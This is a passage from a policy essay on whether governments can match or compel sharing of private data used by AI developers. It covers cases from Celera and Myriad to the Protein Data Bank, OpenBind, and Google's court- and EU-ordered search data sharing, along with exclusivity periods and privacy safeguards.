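Williams also compared genes by the year the public project released them. The project published 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict which year it came out. Papers about a gene increased in the first year after its release and stayed at the higher level. The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as those released in 2002. But when the data ended, scientists were still less likely to have linked the 2003 genes to a disease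 or other trait. The results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each extra year of restrictions and never making it up.

Celera's advantage was not durable, since its rivals only had to wait two years. The harm to research lasted much longer, even though academics could use the data for free. Williams did not estimate whether the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers credit the competition. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera in exchange for releasing its gene data might have been better for society. A government could make the same offer to the owner of an archive that would be expensive to rebuild.

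### How laboratories rebuilt Myriad's database

Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Some variants of these genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but most are harmless. When a test finds a rare variant, the laboratory needs records of other people who carried it to judge whether it is dangerous. Myriad tested almost every American sample, so it had far more records than anyone else. It stopped sharing most of them with public databases in 2004, according to Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024), in *Sorry you asked?*

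*Our Shared Code* reports that Myriad claimed only 3 percent of its tests ended in an uncertain result, compared with about 20 percent at most European laboratories.

The US Supreme Court struck down Myriad's main patent claims on the genes on 13 June 2013. Two companies announced competing tests by noon that day, but Myriad still had its database. No rival could match it alone, so most of them began to pool their data in ClinVar, a free database that the US National Institutes of Health set up in 2013, where laboratories post their judgement of each variant. Doctors and patients also sent in reports they had received from Myriad. Another public resource, BRCA Exchange, combined records from several countries. It listed 11,923 variants in October 2016, still fewer than Myriad had, and 72,467 by March 2024.

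*Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories* (Lincoln, Yang and colleagues, 2017) checked the public data about three years after the ruling. For 98.5 percent of the 2,006 variants that at least two laboratories had judged, the laboratories agreed on whether the variant should affect a patient's care. All the disagreements concerned rare variants, so the researchers estimated that 99.7 percent of patients would get consistent advice. They also cited an earlier comparison with Myriad's own judgements, covering about 1,000 patients, which found 99.8 percent agreement. Several of the researchers worked for Invitae, one of Myriad's competitors.

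Myriad disputed the quality of public data. Its chief medical officer, Johnathan Lancaster, cited a disagreement rate of 17 percent and argued that no laboratory should use such a database for clinical decisions (GenomeWeb, *Genomic Variant Data Sharing Gains Support*, 2018). Lincoln and colleagues got a much lower rate because they included only licensed laboratories with fairly recent data and counted only disagreements that would change a patient's care.

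That way of counting also hides the advantage that Myriad advertised. It groups uncertain variants with harmless ones, because doctors act on neither, so a laboratory that called a variant uncertain would count as agreeing with one that had shown it to be harmless. The study is good evidence that Myriad's rivals could identify dangerous variants within three years, but it can't show whether they could reassure as many patients.

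Myriad has kept most of its BRCA records private. ClinVar's *Myriad Genetics, Inc* page shows that by April 2024 the company had contributed 15,099 judgements about genetic variants, but only 304 concerned BRCA1 or BRCA2, compared with 1,549 for a single bowel cancer gene. The public list is also incomplete. Cook-Deegan and colleagues cite estimates that 43 to 88 percent of BRCA variants, depending on the population, have yet to be found.

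Public money paid for only a small part of this recovery. Patients and insurers paid for the tests, and the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 10,000-fold between 2006 and 2015, which made new records much cheaper to produce. The government provided ClinVar, a shared database for the records, and the court struck down the patents that had stopped other laboratories from testing. Without that ruling, ClinVar would have had very few BRCA records from American laboratories.

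### Why the Protein Data Bank worked

The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory with seven structures. Contributing was voluntary, and many scientists published a description of their protein while keeping the positions of its atoms to themselves. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography recommended that authors deposit their data when they published. Journals and research funders came to require this over the following decade. Authors could at first delay the release for a year, but by the end of the 1990s leading journals expected the data to be public when the article appeared.

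This rule cost governments little, because they were already paying for much of the research. Running the American part of the archive costs about $7 million a year, but producing the structures was far more expensive. The archive's managers have estimated that it would cost about $100,000 to repeat an average one, so replacing all of its roughly 240,000 structures would cost about $24 billion.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the public Protein Data Bank without having to pay for the experiments. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 far outperformed its rivals in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Its lead came from better methods and computing power, since every competitor could use the same archive, and academic groups could therefore come close by the summer of 2021. Later models still depend on the archive.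 The OpenFold Consortium trained OpenFold3 on the public structures and over 13 million synthetic ones, but the models that generate such synthetic structures were themselves trained on laboratory results.

A condition of publication affects only people who want to publish. University scientists need to publish to get jobs and grants, while a drug company can keep its structures private and sell the drug. That is a large part of why the companies' archives contain so many more drug-like molecules than the public archive does.

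### What has OpenBind delivered?

Britain's OpenBind is trying to fill this gap by producing new structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached. The government's science department provided £8 million for its first phase, according to Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper. The project has nine partners, and scientists do the X-ray work at Diamond Light Source, Britain's national synchrotron, which produces very intense X-rays.

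OpenBind made its first release in May 2026. The data all concern one enzyme of enterovirus A71, which causes hand, foot and mouth disease (BioBenchmarks' *OpenBind EV-A71 Structure-Affinity Dataset* (2026)). University of Leeds' *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026) reports 925 cases of a compound binding to the enzyme, from 699 compounds, with binding strength measured for 601 of them.

Anyone can use OpenBind's data, including companies. BioBenchmarks lists a licence that only requires users to credit the source. Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenBind Online* lists a different licence for the data, model and code that also permits commercial use. Pharmaphorum's *OpenBind unveils its first AI model for drug discovery* names Isomorphic Labs as one of OpenBind's industry partners. Isomorphic can combine the public data with whatever it obtains privately from drug companies, which other users cannot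 do.

OpenBind produced 800 measurements in seven months, whereas similar datasets have often taken years (Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery*). Even so, it would have to work more than 70 times as fast to reach its goal of 500,000 structures in five years. The seven months may also overstate its speed, because the structures build on earlier research by another consortium (Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning*, 2026). Money is another constraint, since 500,000 structures would cost £500 million even at £1,000 each, about a hundredth of the historical cost.

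OpenBind could get more from fewer experiments by choosing them well. Rosetta Commons reports that OpenBind concentrates on groups of compounds and viral proteins that are rare in existing data or that current models handle badly. A company with its own laboratory uses the same principle to improve its model cheaply.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government is mostly trying to make better use of data it already has. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The mission connects the department's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*.

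In December 2025 the Energy Department announced more than $320 million for the AI work behind the Genesis Mission, including shared models, automated laboratories and the American Science Cloud. The cloud links scientific datasets, AI models and powerful computers across the national laboratories (GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*). The department had planned to show an early version of the full Genesis platform in 2026 (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026).

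The mission has mostly announced infrastructure for finding and using data, so there is no release comparable to OpenBind's. A data team is bringing the laboratories under common standards (Department of Energy's *Data Team Fact Sheet*). This may be slow. The five drug companies that trained OpenFold3 together had only one kind of record, and they still found preparing their data the hardest part. The national laboratories hold many kinds of records, some decades old, and their staff may no longer know why their predecessors ran a given experiment.

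Access is also narrower than for the Protein Data Bank. The Department of Energy plans to open parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies". The executive order allows for proprietary datasets as well as open ones, and asks the department to write rules on trade secrets and ownership of results. *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026), a presentation by one of the data team's leaders, describes Genesis as a national capability that "compounds scientific advantage over time". Data that serves this purpose may help American developers catch up with each other while staying closed to everyone else.

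The mission could help the current leaders too. Periodic Labs, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among 24 organisations that signed cooperation agreements with the department in December 2025. A developer with its own laboratory can add the government's data to its private records, so its lead over a newcomer would shrink but not disappear.

### China's robot data centres

Chinese governments have paid for robot data, which barely existed before. At state-backed centres in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities, workers record data by remotely operating robots through everyday tasks. Cities, provinces, national programmes and companies share the cost.

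Some of the results are public. A Beijing centre helped to produce RoboMIND, which contains 107,000 recordings of 479 tasks on four kinds of robot. It also includes 5,000 failed attempts with notes on what went wrong, which companies seldom release. In Shanghai, the robot maker AgiBot worked with a state-backed centre and other partners on AgiBot World, a collection of about a million recordings. Researchers can download it, but its licence bars commercial use.

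AgiBot World contains about 3,000 hours of recordings, or 0.6 percent of the half a million hours Generalist used for its GEN-1 model. At the earlier estimate of $40 per hour of teleoperation, recording it again would cost about $120,000, excluding setup. These releases can therefore help a university laboratory get started, but they are far too small to replace Generalist's private collection. A centre can also give recordings to local robot companies without publishing them, which helps only the companies it chooses.

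### When governments give data to chosen companies

The best evidence on this kind of selective access comes from Chinese facial recognition. Police forces hire private companies to analyse video from street cameras, and the companies can use what they learn to develop products for shops and other customers. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies whether such contracts lead to more commercial software.

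The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and matched them to government contracts and to official records of new software. Because a police contract brings money, prestige and political connections as well as data, they compared only companies that had one. They called a contract "data-rich" if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then measured how much each company's software output changed after its first contract.

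Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than those with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20 percent on their earlier output. They also released almost three more products for governments. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The result held after controlling for contract size and local wealth, and after excluding either Beijing and Shanghai or contracts in a company's home province.

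The study has two weaknesses as a measure of the value of data. Beraja and colleagues could not see how much video each company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. They also counted products, which is weak evidence of whether the software sold well or was better than its rivals'. They did, however, find an increase in video-analysis software, the kind that needs the most data.

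The benefits went to a small group that was already ahead. Only 387 of the companies, about one in 20, started with a data-rich police contract. On average, they were older than the companies that started with a data-scarce contract and had already released more software (27 products against 21). Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected companies could discourage others from entering the market, which might slow the whole industry. A public programme can create a private advantage if it hands out data by contract. Rivals cannot get the same data by repeating an experiment, because only the police have the cameras.

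### Which private data can public money match?

Governments can most easily match private data when the measurements don't change and any competent laboratory can make them in the same way, as with gene sequences, protein structures and binding strengths. A big enough public collection of these measurements makes a private one almost worthless.

The five companies behind the federated model have access to about 2.9 times as many drug-relevant structures as public developers do. If error falls in proportion to n^−0.2, where n is the number of structures, the companies' error is 19 percent lower. If OpenBind published 500,000 structures, both groups would add them to their data, and the companies' error would be less than 1 percent lower than that of public developers. But this assumes that the public structures would be as varied as the private ones, and OpenBind's first release covers a single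 viral enzyme.

Public data also has to arrive before a company has turned its private data into patents and products. The Human Genome Project could overtake Celera in two years because its sequencing machines were already running, but the Protein Data Bank needed almost 50 years to become large enough to train AlphaFold 2. If a government starts measuring new materials only after a company has taken the lead, the company may have years to use its data before comparable public data exists.

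Records of product use are much harder for a government to replace. It could pay programmers to try an open-weight coding agent and publish their verdicts, but these would lose value as soon as developers changed the model. To keep collecting new ones, it would have to run a popular product that competed with those of companies such as Cursor. It could also publish driving records, which might help newcomers train their software, but a newcomer would still have to test its own cars on the road to prove that they were safe.

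Companies' records of failed experiments may be the hardest private data for governments to match. Public laboratories can record their own failures, as the Beijing robot centre did, but they don't know which compounds a drug company abandoned over 30 years, or why. Failed trials in patients are even harder to reproduce, because nobody could ethically repeat a trial of a drug that its maker already knows doesn't work, however much money a government offered. To make those records public, a government would have to persuade the company to release them or require it to by law.

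## Should companies be made to share their data?

Several legal rules already make companies hand over data they would otherwise keep private. Lawmakers and judges designed them to weaken a monopoly, give customers control of their own devices, support medical research or check that cars are safe. Supplying AI developers with training data was at most a side effect, so what a rival developer gets varies a lot.

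| Legal tool | Who has to share | What a rival AI developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| US search judgment | Google | Details of web pages and records of users' behaviour, for a search or AI product |
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 6(11) | Google | Daily records of searches and clicks, for search only |
| EU Data Act | Makers of connected devices | Data from the devices of customers who agree, but not for building a competing device |
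| European Health Data Space | Hospitals, drug companies and others with health data | Supervised use of patient records, mostly from 2029 |
| US crash reporting order | Companies with automated vehicles | Short public reports of crashes |

### Google's search data in the United States

In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in web search. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share data with "Qualified Competitors" at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of supplying it. These competitors get a list of every page in Google's search index, with each page's address, the dates Google first saw and last visited it, and a spam score. The list leaves out the pages' contents, so competitors still have to fetch them.

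Google must also share the records of user behaviour used in two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. It can keep its algorithms, ranking signals and finished language models. The court noted in its earlier remedies opinion that Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data used for its older ranking models and got better results. A rival with a good enough algorithm might therefore need much less of Google's data than Google once did.

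AI developers can qualify for the data. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, a company has to meet security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to US security. It may use the data to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or a generative AI product. That seems to allow a company to train the model behind a chatbot on the data, unless the licence restricts this use.

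Qualified competitors can also show Google's results for up to 40 percent of their US searches in the first year. That limit then falls over five years to push them to build their own search engines.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, worries that the judge cut back the government's proposals so far that the data sharing may not work. Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's. The judgment guarantees only two releases of user data in six years. A rival could learn lasting patterns from them, such as which sites people trust for medical advice, but not what people want from a search about this week's news.

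In May 2026 Judge Amit Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing during Google's appeal, because the sharing was still months away. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask for a suspension again (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)). The government has also appealed, seeking to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other partners, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December.

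### Google's search data in Europe

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large platforms, requires Google to give other search engines access to anonymised data on searches, results and clicks. Google has offered such a dataset since March 2024. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that reviewed the European Commission's full decision, the dataset included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That rule removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct searches, and the data was on average four and a half months old. One company took a licence, and it bought only a small sample.

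Small search engines are weakest on rare searches, so Google's filter discarded the data they needed most. On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must comply. The new filter checks the parts of a search instead of the whole. It removes searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as a private person's full name or a bank account number. If only eight people ask whether a heater is safe for a tortoise, their search can stay in the data because every word in it is common.

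Google also has to share which results it showed and where, what people clicked, and how long they spent on the results page. The data must arrive in daily batches that are at least seven days old.

AI chatbots that search the web can receive this data too. Google argued that they were virtual assistants, not search engines, but the Commission replied that a chatbot's search component finds, indexes and ranks web pages as any search engine does. It also judged that rival developers have innovative language models but that Google's chatbots are better at finding things on the web because of Google's search data. To qualify, a developer needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU. It must also have offered the service there for two years, or be less than two years old and have more than €50 million in investment.

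Recipients may use the data only to improve search. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, they can't train general-purpose AI models on it, use it to profile consumers, or systematically copy Google's results. A chatbot developer can therefore use the data to learn which pages to fetch for a question, but not to make the underlying model better at reasoning or writing.

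The Commission set January 2027 as the start date. Google challenged the decision in court in September 2026 and asked the judges to suspend it while they consider the case, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that Bing would gain few users from Google's data. An engine or chatbot that handles far fewer searches than Bing could gain more.

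### Data from devices, patients and crashes

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people and businesses a right to the data generated by their connected products, such as cars, factory robots and heating systems. They can also tell the manufacturer to pass the data to another company. For example, a factory could have the logs of its robot arms sent to a start-up that predicts breakdowns.

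The Data Act is a weak tool for an AI developer trying to catch up. A rival has to persuade each customer to share their data, so it cannot demand Tesla's whole fleet archive. Neither the customer nor the recipient may use the data to develop a connected product that competes with the one it came from. A carmaker could not use a Tesla owner's data to build a competing car, though the Act does allow competing repair and maintenance services. A robot model that runs on the customer's existing robots may also be allowed, since it is software for those robots rather than a rival product.

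The Act also excludes data that a manufacturer derives through complex processing, and data from testing unreleased products, such as a new robot, unless a contract allows sharing. A manufacturer can insist on measures to protect its trade secrets. In exceptional cases it can refuse a request if it can show that sharing would very probably cause it serious economic damage. Companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, such as Google's parent Alphabet, cannot use the Act to obtain other manufacturers' data.

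The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation from 2025, covers patient records. Researchers and companies will apply to a national body for a permit to use the records for purposes that include training and testing AI systems. They will work in a secure computer environment and take out only results that do not identify anyone. Patients can opt out. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and those on genetic and clinical trial data apply from March 2031.

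A small biotechnology company could then train a model on hospital records from several countries, which it could never collect itself. But a drug company would not have to share its binding measurements or protein structures, because those describe molecules and not patients.

In the United States, the road safety regulator has required crash reports from companies with automated vehicles since 2021. Under the version of the rule that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash within five days if its system was running within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Operators of driverless cars must also report less serious crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

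The regulator publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential. In 2025 Tesla withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes, while Waymo let the public read its descriptions. Even a complete report is a short account with no sensor recordings. A rival can use it to decide which situations to simulate, but can't train a driving model on it. The reports are more useful to the public, who can use them to estimate how often each company's cars crash.

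### How the law protects clinical trial results

Governments also protect private results when they want companies to keep paying for experiments. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a cheap copy of a newer drug in the United States usually had to run its own trials, even though regulators already knew the drug worked. About 150 drugs were no longer under patent but still had no cheaper copy. Repeating the trials wasted money and gave some patients a placebo when an effective treatment existed.

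The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic drug makers rely on the original company's trials if they showed that their product delivered the same ingredient to the body in the same way. In return, the original company got a period of regulatory exclusivity, during which nobody else could rely on its results. The EU introduced a similar arrangement in 1987, partly because some member states did not yet grant patents on medicines.

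| Medicine | When the maker of a copy can apply | When it can sell the copy |
|---|---|---|
| US, new chemical ingredient | After 5 years, or 4 if it challenges a patent | Once the regulator has reviewed the application |
| US, biological medicine (made in living cells) | After 4 years | After 12 years |
| EU, most new medicines | After 8 years | After 10 years, or 11 if the original gains an important new use |

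The protection periods start when regulators approve the original medicine, and patents can delay a copy for longer. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to cut the basic period from ten years to nine for future medicines, with extensions up to a maximum of 11.

Exclusivity can cover results that are public. US law also requires companies to publish summaries of many trial results. A rival can read these summaries and an AI developer can train a model on them, but makers of copies still can't use them to get approval. Exclusivity also doesn't stop a rival from running its own trials. Trade-secret law protects unpublished results, but only against theft and breaches of confidence, so a company doesn't break it by repeating the experiment independently.

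A similar rule for AI would let everyone read a company's experimental results but bar rivals from training commercial models on them for some years. It would be harder to enforce because a drug regulator sees every application and knows which trials it relies on, whereas it is hard to tell from outside what data a model was trained on.

### When would a company stop experimenting?

Suppose a materials company can spend $60 million on a programme of experiments. While the results stay private, they earn the company an extra $12 million at the end of each year. Once rivals have the results, competition removes that extra profit. If the company could earn 10 percent a year by investing elsewhere, then in millions of dollars the value today of n private years is

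12 × (1 − 1.1^(−n)) / 0.1

| Years the results stay private | Value today | Gain or loss after paying $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $29.8 million | −$30.2 million |
| 5 | $45.5 million | −$14.5 million |
| 7 | $58.4 million | −$1.6 million |
| 8 | $64.0 million | +$4.0 million |
| 12 | $81.8 million | +$21.8 million |

The company needs to keep its results private for eight years to justify running the experiments. If a law made it share the results immediately, it would not run the experiments, and nobody would have the results.

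Privacy also costs other companies and researchers money. If they would gain $30 million a year from the same results, an eight-year wait costs them about $160 million in today's money. That is worth paying if the company would not have run the experiments without privacy, but it is a pure loss if the company would have run them anyway.

The company needs more protection when the programme might produce nothing useful. If only half of such programmes produced anything useful, even keeping the data private permanently would be worth $60 million on average, just enough for the company to break even.

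If data costs almost nothing to collect, its owner needs little time with exclusive use of it to make collection worthwhile. Google records searches because it needs them to run its search engine, and would continue to do so if it had to share them. The Commission makes this argument in its reply to Google, and adds that Google keeps its incentive to innovate because it keeps its algorithms and shares only part of its data. The Commission's pricing rule follows the same logic. Google can normally charge only for the cost of sharing, plus a reasonable return on the money that sharing ties up. But it may charge more if it shows that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting it.

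### Between secrecy and a duty to share

Under time-limited exclusivity, the materials company would keep its data private for eight years and then have to publish it. Its experiments would stay profitable, and everyone else would still get the results. This suits measurements that stay accurate, such as binding strengths or alloy properties, but not data that goes out of date, such as logs of how programmers use a coding agent. Rivals need that kind of data quickly, which is why the Commission and Google argued over whether search data should be days or months old.

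The company could share its results after five years if rivals made up the shortfall. In the example, the shortfall is $14.5 million in today's money, or about $23.4 million by the fifth year, so four rivals could each pay about $5.8 million. The price is hard to set. Google had charged up to €9 per thousand searches, based partly on what similar data sold for, and the Commission replaced this with a price based on the cost of sharing. That works for searches, but for the materials company it would cover the cost of copying a file and none of the $60 million.

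Federated or supervised access lets rivals learn from data without receiving a copy, as five drug companies did when they trained OpenFold3 together, or as researchers will in the European Health Data Space. This makes leaks less likely and lets the owner withdraw access. But it only partly protects the owner's incentive to produce data, because rivals still get a better model. A government would also struggle to force companies into federated training. Nobody else can inspect the data, so a reluctant company could contribute its least useful records, whereas the drug companies prepared theirs carefully because each wanted the result.

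One option is to require companies to disclose only their failures. If six companies each planned to spend $10 million testing the same idea, and it didn't work, requiring the first to finish to publish its failure could save the other five up to $50 million in total. The first company would lose no sales, because it has no product, but its rivals would no longer waste their money. Failures are also the data most often missing from published papers.

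A duty to publish failures needs a definition of failure, and companies would have an incentive to call abandoned projects paused. US law deals with this for clinical trials by requiring companies to register each trial around when it begins, so outsiders know which results to expect. Even so, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had published only 41 percent of due results on time. Laboratory experiments would be much harder to register, since one automated laboratory can run millions a week. A company that had to publish its failures might also record fewer of them.

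### Privacy, security and trade secrets

The privacy objection is strongest for records of what people do. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches after replacing users' names with numbers. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia, because one number linked all her searches and some of them mentioned her town and family name. Google warned of the same danger in Europe, saying its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches back to named people under the Commission's April 2026 draft.

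The final rules break that link. Google has to remove account names and exact times, group at most three related searches together, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, language and type of device. Contracts forbid recipients from identifying anyone or combining the data with other datasets, and independent auditors check the recipients at least once a year. Google argues that a contract can't make data anonymous and that nobody could reliably detect a breach. That is a fair point, so the protection depends a good deal on how well the audits work.

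Google's lobbying makes it harder to judge how widely others share its concern. PPC Land reports that Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the Commission's consultation and paid several respondents for taking part.

The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, warned in comments on the April draft that the method might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances (Talus, 2026). A government therefore can't assume the method would work for chatbot conversations, for example, which are longer and more personal than searches. Measurements of molecules and alloys don't need to be anonymised because they aren't about people.

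A hostile state could obtain shared data through a recipient. Both search remedies let the authorities exclude risky companies, and Europe requires recipients to process the data in Europe or protect it equally well elsewhere. Each extra copy still gives thieves another target. Supervised access handles this risk better because the data stays in one place.

Disclosing a trade secret cannot be undone. Google told the US court that it would have to "irreversibly disclose" valuable assets before the appeal had finished.

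MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports the argument, which is strong because a court that later sided with Google could order rivals to delete the files but could not make their engineers forget what they had learned. Judge Mehta's requirement of 45 days' notice partly addresses this problem by giving Google a chance to object before it shares any data.

Google also argued in Europe that rivals would copy its results and profit from its investment without paying. The Commission answered that rivals get records of what users did, not the algorithms, and may not use the records to reproduce Google's results. That answer would be weaker for a drug company, because a protein structure is itself the valuable result, and a rival that had it would need nothing else from the company's laboratory.

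### Where a duty to share would widen competition

Web search data is the best candidate for mandatory sharing, because Google would collect it anyway and small rivals can't get enough of it. Hospital records are similar, since doctors write them to treat patients. In both cases, a duty to share would do little to reduce collection, and the main task is to protect the people whose data is shared.

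Coding agents also produce data as a by-product, but requiring companies to share it would achieve less, because the records soon go out of date and many customers would object to a competitor seeing their code. Regulators could help small developers more by making sure that customers can take their own records to another supplier.

Driving falls between the two. Tesla collects data from customers who would drive anyway, while Waymo has to pay for every driverless mile. Requiring companies to share all their data would make Waymo's investment less attractive. Requiring them to share only sensor recordings of serious crashes would reduce each company's lead very little, and would let every developer test its software against the same dangerous situations. Companies would have to disclose much more than they do in today's short crash reports, and would need to blur faces and number plates first.

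Requiring companies to share data immediately would do the most harm where they pay for each experiment, as with automated laboratories, drug companies' protein structures and Generalist's recordings of people handling objects. These companies could respond by running fewer experiments or moving them to countries without such a rule. Letting companies keep their data private for several years before publishing it would suit the laboratories and drug companies better. Generalist has a weaker case for even that much protection, because a well-funded rival could make similar recordings within about a year.

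The case for compulsory release is strongest for data from failed clinical trials, because rivals cannot ethically repeat the trials and patients took risks so that doctors would learn something. The company also has no sales of the failed drug to protect. It may still be working on a related drug, which could justify delaying release by a few years, but not permanent secrecy.
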